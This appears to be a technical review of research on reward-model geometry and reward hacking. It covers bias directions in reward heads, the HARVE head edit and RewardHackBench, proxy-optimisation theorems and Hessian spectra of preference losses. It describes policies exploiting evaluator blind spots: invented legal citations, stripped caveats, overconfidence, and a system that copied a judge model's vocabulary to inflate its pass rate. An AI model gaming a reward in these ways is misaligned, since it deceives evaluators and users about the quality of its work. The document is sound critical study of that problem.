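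The directions are probably not perpendicular. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either one raises the score, which suggests that the contrasting texts also differ in something else that the head rewards. The same reward model's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity also overlap, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.92. Six named concepts may therefore correspond to only two or three separate directions.

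Nadaf also added each concept direction to the activations in varying amounts. The score changed linearly, which Nadaf takes as a sign that the model represents the concept linearly. But the slopes are 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosines for all six concepts, and a linear head produces a straight line with a slope proportional to the cosine for any direction. The result is therefore little evidence about how the model represents these concepts.

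Directions at the last layer are also weak evidence of where a judgement forms. Nadaf split the score into a sum of layer contributions for one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, and the last layers contributed most. But swapping in activations from the rejected response had its largest effect at the first layer. Over three such pairs, ranking components by contribution and ranking them by the effect of swapping gave a mean correlation of −0.26. A late layer can contribute a lot and still be replaceable, because other parts of the network carry the same information.

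### Biases that one direction removes

Fein and colleagues remove biases directly from the hidden state, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. For length, they take the unit vector p that points from concise to verbose correct answers, and subtract the component of each hidden state along it before the reward head computes the score. With a linear head, this is the same as editing the head:

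wᵀ(h − (pᵀh)p) = (w − (wᵀp)p)ᵀh.

Editing one direction removed most of the length bias in several models. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. The edit raised its accuracy on verbose answers to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B improved from 71% to 81% on verbose answers. Skywork-Llama-8B improved only from 68% to 70%, and was still more accurate on concise answers. An older model based on DeBERTa lost its strong preference for verbose answers, but its accuracy on them fell from 84% to 47%, so all of its apparent skill had come from length.

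Hedging gave the clearest result. Before the edit, putting a hedge in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain.

Fein and colleagues needed more than one direction to represent position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in a list of options. For multiple-choice questions, they built a set of directions for positions A to D and removed all of them. On one mathematics dataset, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3 for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

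The length edit also worked in best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. That test used new length directions, estimated from AlpacaEval responses instead of mathematics problems, so the length direction may differ between kinds of prompt. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model. The accuracy of the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, and their scores had barely correlated with length before the edit.

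### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as "high-complexity" biases, which can't be fixed using a single direction. To support this distinction, they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, removed the direction it found, and trained another. The table shows the range of the classifiers' area under the curve (AUC) across five reward models. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

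| Bias | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

These numbers don't show that the resistant biases occupy more directions. If style were spread over many directions, a second classifier should still have found it after the first removal, but in four of the five models that classifier's AUC was below 0.54, close to guessing. The second classifier detected length better, with an AUC of 0.66 in Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, although length belongs to the supposedly simple group. Style differs in that the first classifier was already mediocre, so most of the information about style is either non-linear or absent from the last hidden state.

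Sycophancy is difficult for a different reason. The classifier mostly couldn't separate agreement with a user who was wrong from agreement with a user who was right. Fein and colleagues infer that both kinds of agreement share a direction, so removing it removes both. On one set of tasks, the edit reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, the edited AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

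So even a bias that lies along a single direction can be impossible to remove cleanly, if that direction also carries something useful. Stated confidence shows the same problem in a milder form. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing three directions, for low, medium and high confidence, raised the correlation between the confidence the model preferred and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated to begin with, the same edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

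### One direction for each hacking pattern

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, extend this kind of edit to several directions at once. They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 patterns. Each pair has a sound response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the flaws include made-up sources, missing elements of a legal test, and the removal of appropriate caveats ("hedge stripping"). GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions from sound answers that two attorneys had drafted or revised, and three law students reviewed the pairs. In one pair, a tenant asks about defences against eviction, and the hacked answer adds a citation to a nonexistent court case. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and include fluent answers to the wrong question.

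The hacked legal answers are almost exactly as long as the sound ones, with a mean length ratio of 1.01, so a preference for length can't explain much of the result. Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall, but there were some severe failures. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, preferred the sound answer in only 21% of the hedge-stripping pairs.

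The edit, also called HARVE, has four steps:

1. On a small training set, find the three or four legal patterns on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each pattern k, take the training pairs in which the hacked response scored higher. Average the differences between hacked and sound hidden states, and scale the result to length one. This is the hacking direction vₖ.
3. Compute P, the matrix that projects any vector onto the space spanned by these directions.
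4. Replace the reward head w with w − αPw, with α chosen on a separate development set.

For a single direction and α = 1, this is the same edit as in mechanistic reward shaping. The network below the head does not change.

According to the paper's text, the preference for sound responses rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted patterns, and ended 13.7 points above the better of two fine-tuned alternatives. The per-model results imply a larger average gain of about 24.0 points, with a range from 15 to 36. The gain is large by either figure. The per-model results also show that three of the eight models got slightly worse on patterns outside the target set, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the text says all eight improved.

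The edit does more than remove sensitivity. For any direction v in the edited space, the new slope is

(w − αPw)ᵀv = (1 − α)wᵀv.

With α = 1 the slope would be zero, but Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, which reversed the slope in all eight models. In RM-Mistral, with α = 2.50, the edited head penalises movement along the hacking directions one and a half times as strongly as the original rewarded it. This helps on the benchmark because every flawed response there moves in roughly the expected direction. A policy could exploit the reversed slope by moving in the opposite direction, for example by adding excessive caveats if the head penalises removing them.

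### Do the hacking directions interact?

Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that reward hacking has a multidimensional structure in the hidden states and arises from interacting directions. They base the second claim on an experiment that splits each hacking direction into a part along a style direction and a part perpendicular to it. They estimated the style direction by comparing the longest quarter of sound responses with the shortest quarter. The average cosine between the hacking directions and the style direction was 0.40, so style accounts for about 16% of a typical hacking direction's squared length.

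They then removed each part separately from the head. On average, removing the style direction lowered the preference for sound responses on targeted patterns by 0.8 points, and removing the style-free remainder raised it by 5.3. Removing the full hacking direction raised it by 16.7, far more than the sum of the two. In individual models, removing the style direction lowered the preference by 15.4 points for InternLM2-reward-1.8B and raised it by 8.6 for GRM-Llama-3.2, while removing the full direction raised it for every model, by 8.7 to 27.9 points.

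A linear head can't make directions interact, because the score is a sum of independent contributions from perpendicular directions. If a hacked and a sound response differ along the hacking direction, removing the full direction changes the gap between their scores by exactly the sum of the changes from the two partial removals, so the extra gain must come from something other than the linear head.

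One source is that the benchmark counts only which response scores higher, ignoring the margin. Suppose a hacked response leads by 1.0 point, of which style contributes 0.4, the rest of the hacking direction 0.7, and everything else −0.1. Removing style leaves a lead of 0.6, and removing the rest of the direction leaves 0.3, so the reward model still prefers the hacked response in both cases. Removing the full direction leaves −0.1, which flips the preference. The effects on the preference rate therefore don't add up, even though the effects on the score do.

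Geometry is another reason the effects needn't add up, even in the scores. Most pairs don't differ exactly along the hacking direction. For them, removing the full direction takes out one line in a plane, whereas removing both of its parts takes out the whole plane. A cleaner experiment would remove the whole plane and report average score gaps, which would have to add up exactly at a fixed α. Directions could still interact in the non-linear layers below the head, but an experiment that edits only the head can't detect that.

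The claim that the style direction captures more than length also calls for caution. It rests on a weak correlation, 0.20 on average, between movement along the style direction and the difference in length between hacked and sound responses. But the benchmark holds length nearly constant within most pairs, which would weaken the correlation even if the direction represented only length.

### How many hacking directions are there?

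The claim of multiple dimensions is plausible, but the method nearly guarantees it. With three or four patterns per model, the method can find at most three or four directions, and it discards a direction only if the singular value is below 0.000001. Four almost parallel directions would still count as four. The singular values would show how much the directions overlap, and a participation ratio computed from them would be a better measure of the number of dimensions than the number of patterns.

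Small samples make the directions look more separate than they are. Each direction is an average over 3 to 20 fooled pairs, with a mean of nine. The quirks of so few examples differ from pattern to pattern, and in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular. Two patterns with the same underlying direction could therefore produce clearly different estimates.

Using only the fooled pairs also guarantees a positive cosine between the average hacking direction and w. The hacked response scores higher in every fooled pair by definition, so the average difference between hidden states must have a positive dot product with w. Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.24 for fooled pairs and −0.05 for all pairs, and take this as a sign that fooled pairs isolate the feature that the reward model rewards, but the selection alone would make the first figure positive.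 For legalese padding in InternLM2-reward-20B, the cosine is −0.50 over all 20 pairs and +0.32 over the three that fooled the model. The direction from those three pairs describes exceptions, because legalese padding usually lowers this model's score.

The edit also affected patterns that played no part in it, which gives some independent evidence on whether different flaws share directions. Every hacking direction came from legal examples, but after the edit six of the eight models got better at rejecting fluent answers to the wrong question, two of them by 17 and 18 points. So at least some of what the edit changed is common to different kinds of flaw. On the "style over substance" patterns, though, three models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. There are therefore probably fewer separate directions than patterns, but more than one.

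### Edited heads and trained policies

The new head w − αPw is still a single vector that weights features differently, however many hacking directions the edit covers. The number of directions in P can't tell us whether the new head is harder to exploit, because that depends on what a policy learns to do when it is optimised against that head.

Liu, Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a policy against an edited model. Nadaf suggests editing the head to suppress the agreement concept, but also leaves open whether such an edit would carry over to training. The best-of-64 tests by Fein and colleagues come closest to such training, but they select from responses that an unchanged policy has already written. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, none of 30 published works on mitigating such biases reports the evidence needed to tell whether a bias disappeared or was replaced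 by another.

The same paper reports an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a penalty on the number of tokens. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The experiment penalized length explicitly rather than editing the reward model's head, but the reward model is one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and they found that a hedge before the correct answer lowered its accuracy by 27 points. Once longer responses no longer raised the score, sounding certain was probably one of the easiest ways left to raise it.

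## Can a policy exploit what the reward model ignores?

If the score does not depend on some quality, training does not directly push the policy to protect or damage it. In the earlier toy example, where the score covered accuracy but not care with sources, quality fell because the policy moved effort from care with sources to accuracy. The argument that too few sensitive directions cause harm therefore also assumes that neglecting what the score leaves out makes it easier to raise what the score includes.

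### A proxy that covers only some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states this argument as a theorem. In its model, a state of the world s has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The proxy, which corresponds to the reward model's score, rises with J of these attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the others. A state is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses up a shared resource. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

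By Theorem 1, if optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute ended above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the optimiser could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and score higher, so the old one could not have been the final state.

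This doesn't yet establish any harm, because the minimum may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which utility must fall below any chosen level u:

1. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact, which means that it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or bad.
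2. At least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum. How low depends on u.

Compactness is also necessary for the general result, because without it the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns are the usual way to satisfy it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and show that compactness holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and two technical conditions are met. With constant returns, there may be no loss. For example, if utility is the sum of three attributes and the constraint caps that sum at 15, shifting effort between them leaves utility at 15.

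### Three attributes and one budget

Let a be the accuracy of a response, d its level of detail and c its care with sources. True quality is a + d + c, the score is a + d, and no attribute can go below zero. The budget is

a² + d² + c² ≤ 75,

so each further unit of an attribute costs more than the last. Training starts from a policy that takes great care with sources but is often inaccurate. One possible path to the highest score is:

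| a, d, c | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6, 6, 1.7 | 12 | 13.7 |
| 6.1, 6.1, 0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

Quality rises at first because the policy starts with too little accuracy and more care than it needs. The sensitivities of a, d and c are initially 0.5, 0.1 and 0.07, so the score covers the two attributes on which effort is most valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this case optimisation improves utility near the starting state, as long as it wastes no resources. The sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5). Beyond that point, the most valuable attribute is care with sources, which the score omits. The last quarter-point gain in score lowers quality by about 1.5 points, because cutting care that is already low frees very little of the budget.

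The damage is limited here because care stops at zero. But a response can do worse than cite nothing by inventing sources. Suppose that c can fall to −25, and that each unit below zero frees one unit of the budget. The policy can then reach a = d = 7.1, for a score of 14.1 and a quality of −10.9. Lowering the minimum for c further reduces quality without limit, as Theorem 2 predicts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a similar case, a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

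### The same score without the shared budget

With a separate ceiling of 7 for each attribute instead of the budget, the policy can raise accuracy and detail to 7 without lowering care with sources, which stays at 7. The score rises to 14 and quality to 21. The score still omits care, but this does no harm, because an ignored direction is dangerous only if neglecting it frees something the policy can use to raise the score.

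The omission is also harmless if the budget remains but c has to stay at its starting value of 7. The policy then does best with a = d = 3.6, for a score of 7.2 and a quality of 14.2. That quality is below the possible 15 but well above the 12.2 reached when the policy can lower care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the missing attributes stay fixed, a suitably chosen proxy rises by exactly as much as utility does.

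Some qualities of a text compete for a shared resource. A response of fixed length has less room for caveats if it contains more examples, and a sentence that sounds certain can't also express doubt. Other qualities improve together. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) give the example of reasoning effort, which improves both accuracy and coherence. Work on a measured quality can therefore also improve an unmeasured one. They argue that this correlation reduces the distortion caused by incomplete measurement, but doesn't remove it unless the correlation is perfect.

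A score can also rise without an unrewarded quality getting worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an automatic revision to the prompt of a deployed defect-finding system. The revision copied the preferred vocabulary of the language model that judged the system's explanations, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. This was reward hacking, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

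We therefore can't tell from the reward model's spectrum alone whether an ignored direction is dangerous. We also need to know which qualities the policy can trade against each other, which depends on the policy and the task.

### Partial neglect and the distortion index

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an agent that optimises only the proxy, whereas Wang and Huang let a policy keep some of its original tendency towards quality. In their model, a share λ of the policy's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the true objective. An attribute with true weight w and reward weight r has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. Wang and Huang prove that attributes outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would under the true objective, and usually get less.

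The three-attribute example fits this model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it and the total effort is 75 units. With λ = 0.5, the policy settles at a = d = 5.8 and c = 2.9, which gives a quality of 14.4. So even a partial inclination towards quality prevents most of the loss.

The distortion index, which Nadaf's library adopts, is an attribute's effective weight divided by its true weight. Wang and Huang state that a covered attribute with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but the example contradicts this. Lowering the reward weights of accuracy and detail from 1 to 0.9 makes their index 0.95, but the policy still spends about 33 units of effort on accuracy, when the best allocation would be 25. Because effort is limited, whether an attribute gets too much or too little depends on how its index compares with those of the other attributes. A developer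 who used 1 as the threshold could get the direction of the distortion wrong.

### A score that includes everything can do worse

A score can respond to every attribute and still lead to a worse result than one that leaves an attribute out. With the same budget and attributes that can't go below zero, the score 10a + d + c is highest at a = 8.6 and d = c = 0.9, where quality is 10.3. The score that ignored care completely led to a quality of 12.2.

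In this example, the final quality is 15 times the cosine of the angle between the score's weights and the true weights. The cosine is 0.82 for the score that omits care and 0.69 for the score that overweights accuracy. The number of omitted attributes affects the final quality only by changing this angle.

The score 10a + d + c also has ignored directions, even though it includes every attribute. If accuracy falls by 1 while detail and care each rise by 5, the score stays the same and quality rises by 9. Any linear score of three attributes is constant along a plane of directions. This is true even of the perfect score a + d + c, where it does no harm because quality is constant along the same plane. The number of outputs is a poor measure of how much a reward model leaves out. Wang and Huang argue from these ignored directions that a reward model with a single output covers only one dimension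 of quality, however complex it is inside. But their own theorem counts every attribute with a positive reward weight as covered, even when a single number combines them all.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about scores that include every attribute. They were responding in part to Neth's objection, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as optimisation gets stronger without limit, expected human value ends up at η or lower, whatever the starting distribution and the method of optimisation.

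Cross and colleagues then consider proxies that increase with every attribute people value but may weigh the attributes differently. When the set of possible states is bounded, such a proxy can be η-catastrophic if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, has a value of η or less. In the three-attribute example, the frontier includes the state with a = 8.7 and none of the other two attributes, so some proxy that increases with all three leads to a quality of 8.7. They illustrate the result with an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

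Two further theorems concern proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In the first, there are finitely many states, and people consider none of them perfect. A proxy that leads to the worst state can then pass any test that allows disagreement on even one state. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, and a proxy could give the correct value to three of them but the highest value to the one that causes a crash. In the second theorem, states vary continuously, and the proxy may differ from human values by more than a set tolerance with only a small probability. However small the tolerance and probability are, a catastrophic proxy exists, because adding a thin spike to a proxy at the worst state creates one.

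In both theorems the proxy fails by overvaluing a bad state, so they don't support the idea that it fails because it is sensitive to too few directions. They also prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not particularly natural and that they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict test. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and their model makes none.

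### Does a narrower reward help?

If a complete reward is too hard to write, a designer might use a proxy that rewards only a narrow part of the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when this is guaranteed to be safe. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

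One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. The true reward and this proxy are an unhackable pair, because the worst the robot can do while raising its proxy score is swap the kitchen for another room of equal value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. In this setting, leaving items out of the proxy is safe only if their total value is no greater than that of any single item it includes.

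Even the safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every pair of reward functions is hackable when all stochastic policies are allowed. A pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one is constant. The result still holds when only policies close to optimal for the proxy are considered.

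Expected reward is linear in the probabilities a policy assigns. For one prompt, it is the sum over all responses y of π(y)·r(y), where π(y) is the probability of y and r(y) is its reward. Policies with equal expected reward therefore form parallel planes in the space of probabilities. Leaving something out of a reward usually tilts these planes. If the planes of two rewards are not parallel, some small change to the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

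This standard is so strict that even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can fail it. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and scores of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 1 and a score of 1. A policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages a higher true reward, 1.2, but a lower score, 0.8. Switching from the second policy to the first would raise the score and lower the true reward, so the pair of true reward and score is hackable. But maximising the score still leads to the best response, and best-of-N is also safe because it uses only the ranking.

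The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a given language model. It requires a set of policies that fills some region of the space of probabilities, and a network's policies don't, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets that don't fill a region, one with an unhackable pair and one without.

A hackable pair need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that we cannot tell from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. With a narrower reward, we therefore lose the guarantee of safety, but how much quality we lose depends on which policies training reaches.

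### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. In this hypothesis, the true reward is a function of many features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator's score is C(z), where C is a "compression operator" that gives the same score to different kinds of behaviour. For instance, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally well. The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to this compression, strong optimisation that pushes the policy into the evaluator's blind spots, and repeated adaptation of the policy and evaluator to each other.

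According to the survey, optimisation forces the policy into the evaluator's "null space", meaning the directions along which the score does not change. Taken literally, this can't be the whole mechanism, because moving along those directions doesn't raise the score. The missing step, which the survey also gives, is that high scores take less work to reach in the evaluator's blind spots. The shared budget matters here too, because a fabricated proof takes less work than a valid one.

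Compression alone is neither sufficient nor necessary for reward hacking. The true reward is also a single number that summarises many features, so it too gives equal values to different responses. Wahi points out that a single score can preserve the whole ordering a task requires. In Wahi's toy example, five possible outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. No two outputs share a score, so the score does not merge any of them. Yet as N grows, best-of-N first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, because the two highest scores belong to poor outputs.

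It is unclear what the hypothesis predicts about how a reward model's measured dimension affects exploitation. On the natural reading, a reward model with fewer sensitive directions compresses more, so policies should exploit it sooner. But the survey's methods for reducing compression include splitting the reward into several parts and information bottlenecks, which make the reward model discard information irrelevant to preferences. An information bottleneck could well lower the number of sensitive directions. If it also reduced hacking, that would be a success for the hypothesis by the survey's account, although the natural reading predicts the opposite.

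Wang and Huang make the more definite prediction that the same language model will neglect unevaluated qualities more when it has more tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that many pairs of tools add another for how the two work together. If every pair does, 4 tools give 10 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. An evaluation that can cover 5 dimensions per tool would cover all the dimensions in the first case and less than half in the second. Wang and Huang leave the experiment to future work, and it would test the effect of the number of qualities at stake, not the number of directions to which a reward model is sensitive.

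No one seems to have tested the link between measured dimension and hacking, which is unsurprising given the lack of published spectra for reward models that score text. A fair test would be to train several reward models to the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs but with different covariance-weighted spectra, for example by varying the width of a layer before the head, then optimise the same policy against each and compare the true reward at equal Kullback-Leibler divergence. Matching accuracy is important because a narrow layer can also make a reward model worse at judging ordinary responses, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of dimension.

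## How many directions do the preference data pin down?

The toy scores in the last section had weights chosen by hand. A real reward model learns its weights from a finite set of preference pairs, and some changes to the weights hardly affect how well it fits those pairs. The curvature of the training loss shows which changes these are. The pairs determine a weight closely if the loss rises steeply whenever that weight moves, whereas many values fit equally well if the loss stays level. The relevant Hessian here is therefore the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the reward model's weights.

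### The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss

Consider only the reward head w, and keep the rest of the network fixed. For each pair, let Δh be the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The model's predicted probability of the annotator's choice is p = σ(wᵀΔh), and the loss is −log p. Differentiating once with respect to w gives −(1 − p)Δh. Differentiating again and adding up all the pairs gives the Hessian:

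H = Σ p(1 − p) Δh Δhᵀ.

If the annotator had chosen the other response, Δh would become −Δh and p would become 1 − p, which leaves H unchanged. At a given w, the curvature therefore depends on which responses the annotators compared, not on which they preferred.

Along a unit vector v, the curvature is Σ p(1 − p)(vᵀΔh)². It is large if many closely matched pairs differ along v, and zero only if no pair of any kind differs along v.

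*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this matrix, called the Fisher information, to choose which pairs annotators should label. With enough pairs, the matrix's inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a standard error of about 1/√λ.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, each with p(1 − p) = 0.2. The responses differ by one unit of accuracy in every pair, but by one invented source in only five pairs. The eigenvalue for accuracy is about 2,000, so the standard error of its weight is about 0.02. The eigenvalue for invented sources is about 1, so the standard error of that weight is also about 1. If the true weight on invented sources is −1, the trained weight could easily be −2 or 0.

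To turn these eigenvalues into a count, we have to decide how much we knew about the weights before seeing the data. If our prior for the weights had a standard deviation of s in every direction, the data supply a share λ/(λ + 1/s²) of what we know about each direction afterwards, where λ is its eigenvalue. Adding up these shares gives the effective number of directions the data determine. With s = 1, accuracy adds almost exactly 1 and invented sources add 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Like other counts based on weights, this one depends on the units.

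Each pair adds a matrix of rank one to H, so 1,000 pairs leave at least 3,096 of 4,096 directions exactly flat. Hundreds of thousands of pairs may leave none exactly flat, but many could still be nearly flat. Luo and colleagues decomposed a covariance matrix that is closely related to H but lacks the factor p(1 − p) and has the mean difference subtracted. They infer from its thousands of eigenvectors that it yields many meaningful preference directions, but a matrix of that size has as many eigenvectors even if it comes from ten pairs. We need the eigenvalues to find out how many directions the data determine.

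### What a single pair contributes

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses have the same score, 0.105 when their scores differ by 2, and 0.0066 when they differ by 5. For the same Δh, a pair whose scores differ by 5 therefore contributes about 1/38 as much curvature as a pair with equal scores. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with very different scores to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

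Labels also carry less information when annotators are inattentive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models attention as a factor β that multiplies the true difference in reward before it affects the annotator's choice. The information in a label is then proportional to β², so if attention halves, a developer needs four times as many closely matched pairs for the same precision.

A thousand closely matched pairs that all differ in the same way give information about only one direction. Shen and colleagues therefore choose pairs that maximise the determinant of H. The determinant is the product of H's eigenvalues, so it is zero if any direction is completely flat. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods from classical experimental design were among the most accurate and most stable.

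Curvature can be low even when the data are informative. Suppose the more accurate response wins every comparison. The loss keeps falling as the weight on accuracy grows, so the margins widen and the curvature approaches zero, even though the data clearly show that accuracy matters. At a margin of 5, the loss on a pair is 0.007. Doubling the weight lowers the loss to nearly zero, but reversing the weight's sign raises it to 5. The pairs therefore set a lower limit on the weight but no upper limit. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) notes a similar effect in language models, where one factor in the Hessian shrinks as the predictions sharpen.

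A small eigenvalue is therefore only a first sign of an undetermined direction. A more reliable test is to move the weights a substantial distance both ways along that direction and recompute the loss.

### Outliers and bulk in classifiers

The reward head is a tiny part of a reward model, which can have billions of other weights. *PILAF* (2025) derives the Hessian of the preference loss with respect to all the weights. Its Gauss-Newton part has the same form as H, but with Δh replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two scores. The other part contains second derivatives of the scores and is zero on average if the model's probabilities match those of the annotators.

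Most of what researchers know about such spectra comes from classifiers. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained small networks (4,022 to 5,510 weights) to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, with each cluster as its own class. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues formed a "bulk" near zero, and a few outliers were much larger. In the clearest cases, the number of outliers equaled the number of classes. In a separate test on 1,000 handwritten digits, increasing the hidden layer from 10 units to 70 did not change the number of outliers.

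However, the count depended heavily on the cut-off. For one network with 20 classes, cutting at the largest gap between eigenvalues gave 2 outliers, cutting at the largest ratio gave 3, and choosing a threshold from the shape of the curve gave 21.

The pattern also appears in much larger networks. Papyan (*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, 2018) found roughly one outlier eigenvalue per class in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard datasets. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and most of the bulk came from the other part. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (*A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) computed a separate Hessian for each layer and found as many outliers as classes in almost every one. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the ten largest eigenvalues for the image classifier ResNet-50,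 trained on ten classes. Eight were clear outliers, between 20.5 and 828.6, while the median in the bulk was 0.0134.

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explains why the number of classes matters. The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian is an average of outer products of gradients, without their mean subtracted. The gradients in each class have a large mean, and these class means produce the main outliers.

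The network's design also affects the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues examined image classifiers with 460,000 to more than 10 million weights, and found that over 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Large outliers appeared mainly in networks without batch normalization, an operation that rescales activations using statistics from each training batch. In the smallest classifier without it, there were so many eigenvalues near zero that together they still made up almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues.

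### Does learning happen in a few directions?

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) tracked the loss gradient while networks learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten classes in each dataset. Early in training, almost all of the gradient's squared length became concentrated in the space spanned by the Hessian's ten leading eigenvectors, and this space changed little after about 100 steps. They suggested that most of the learning might happen within it.

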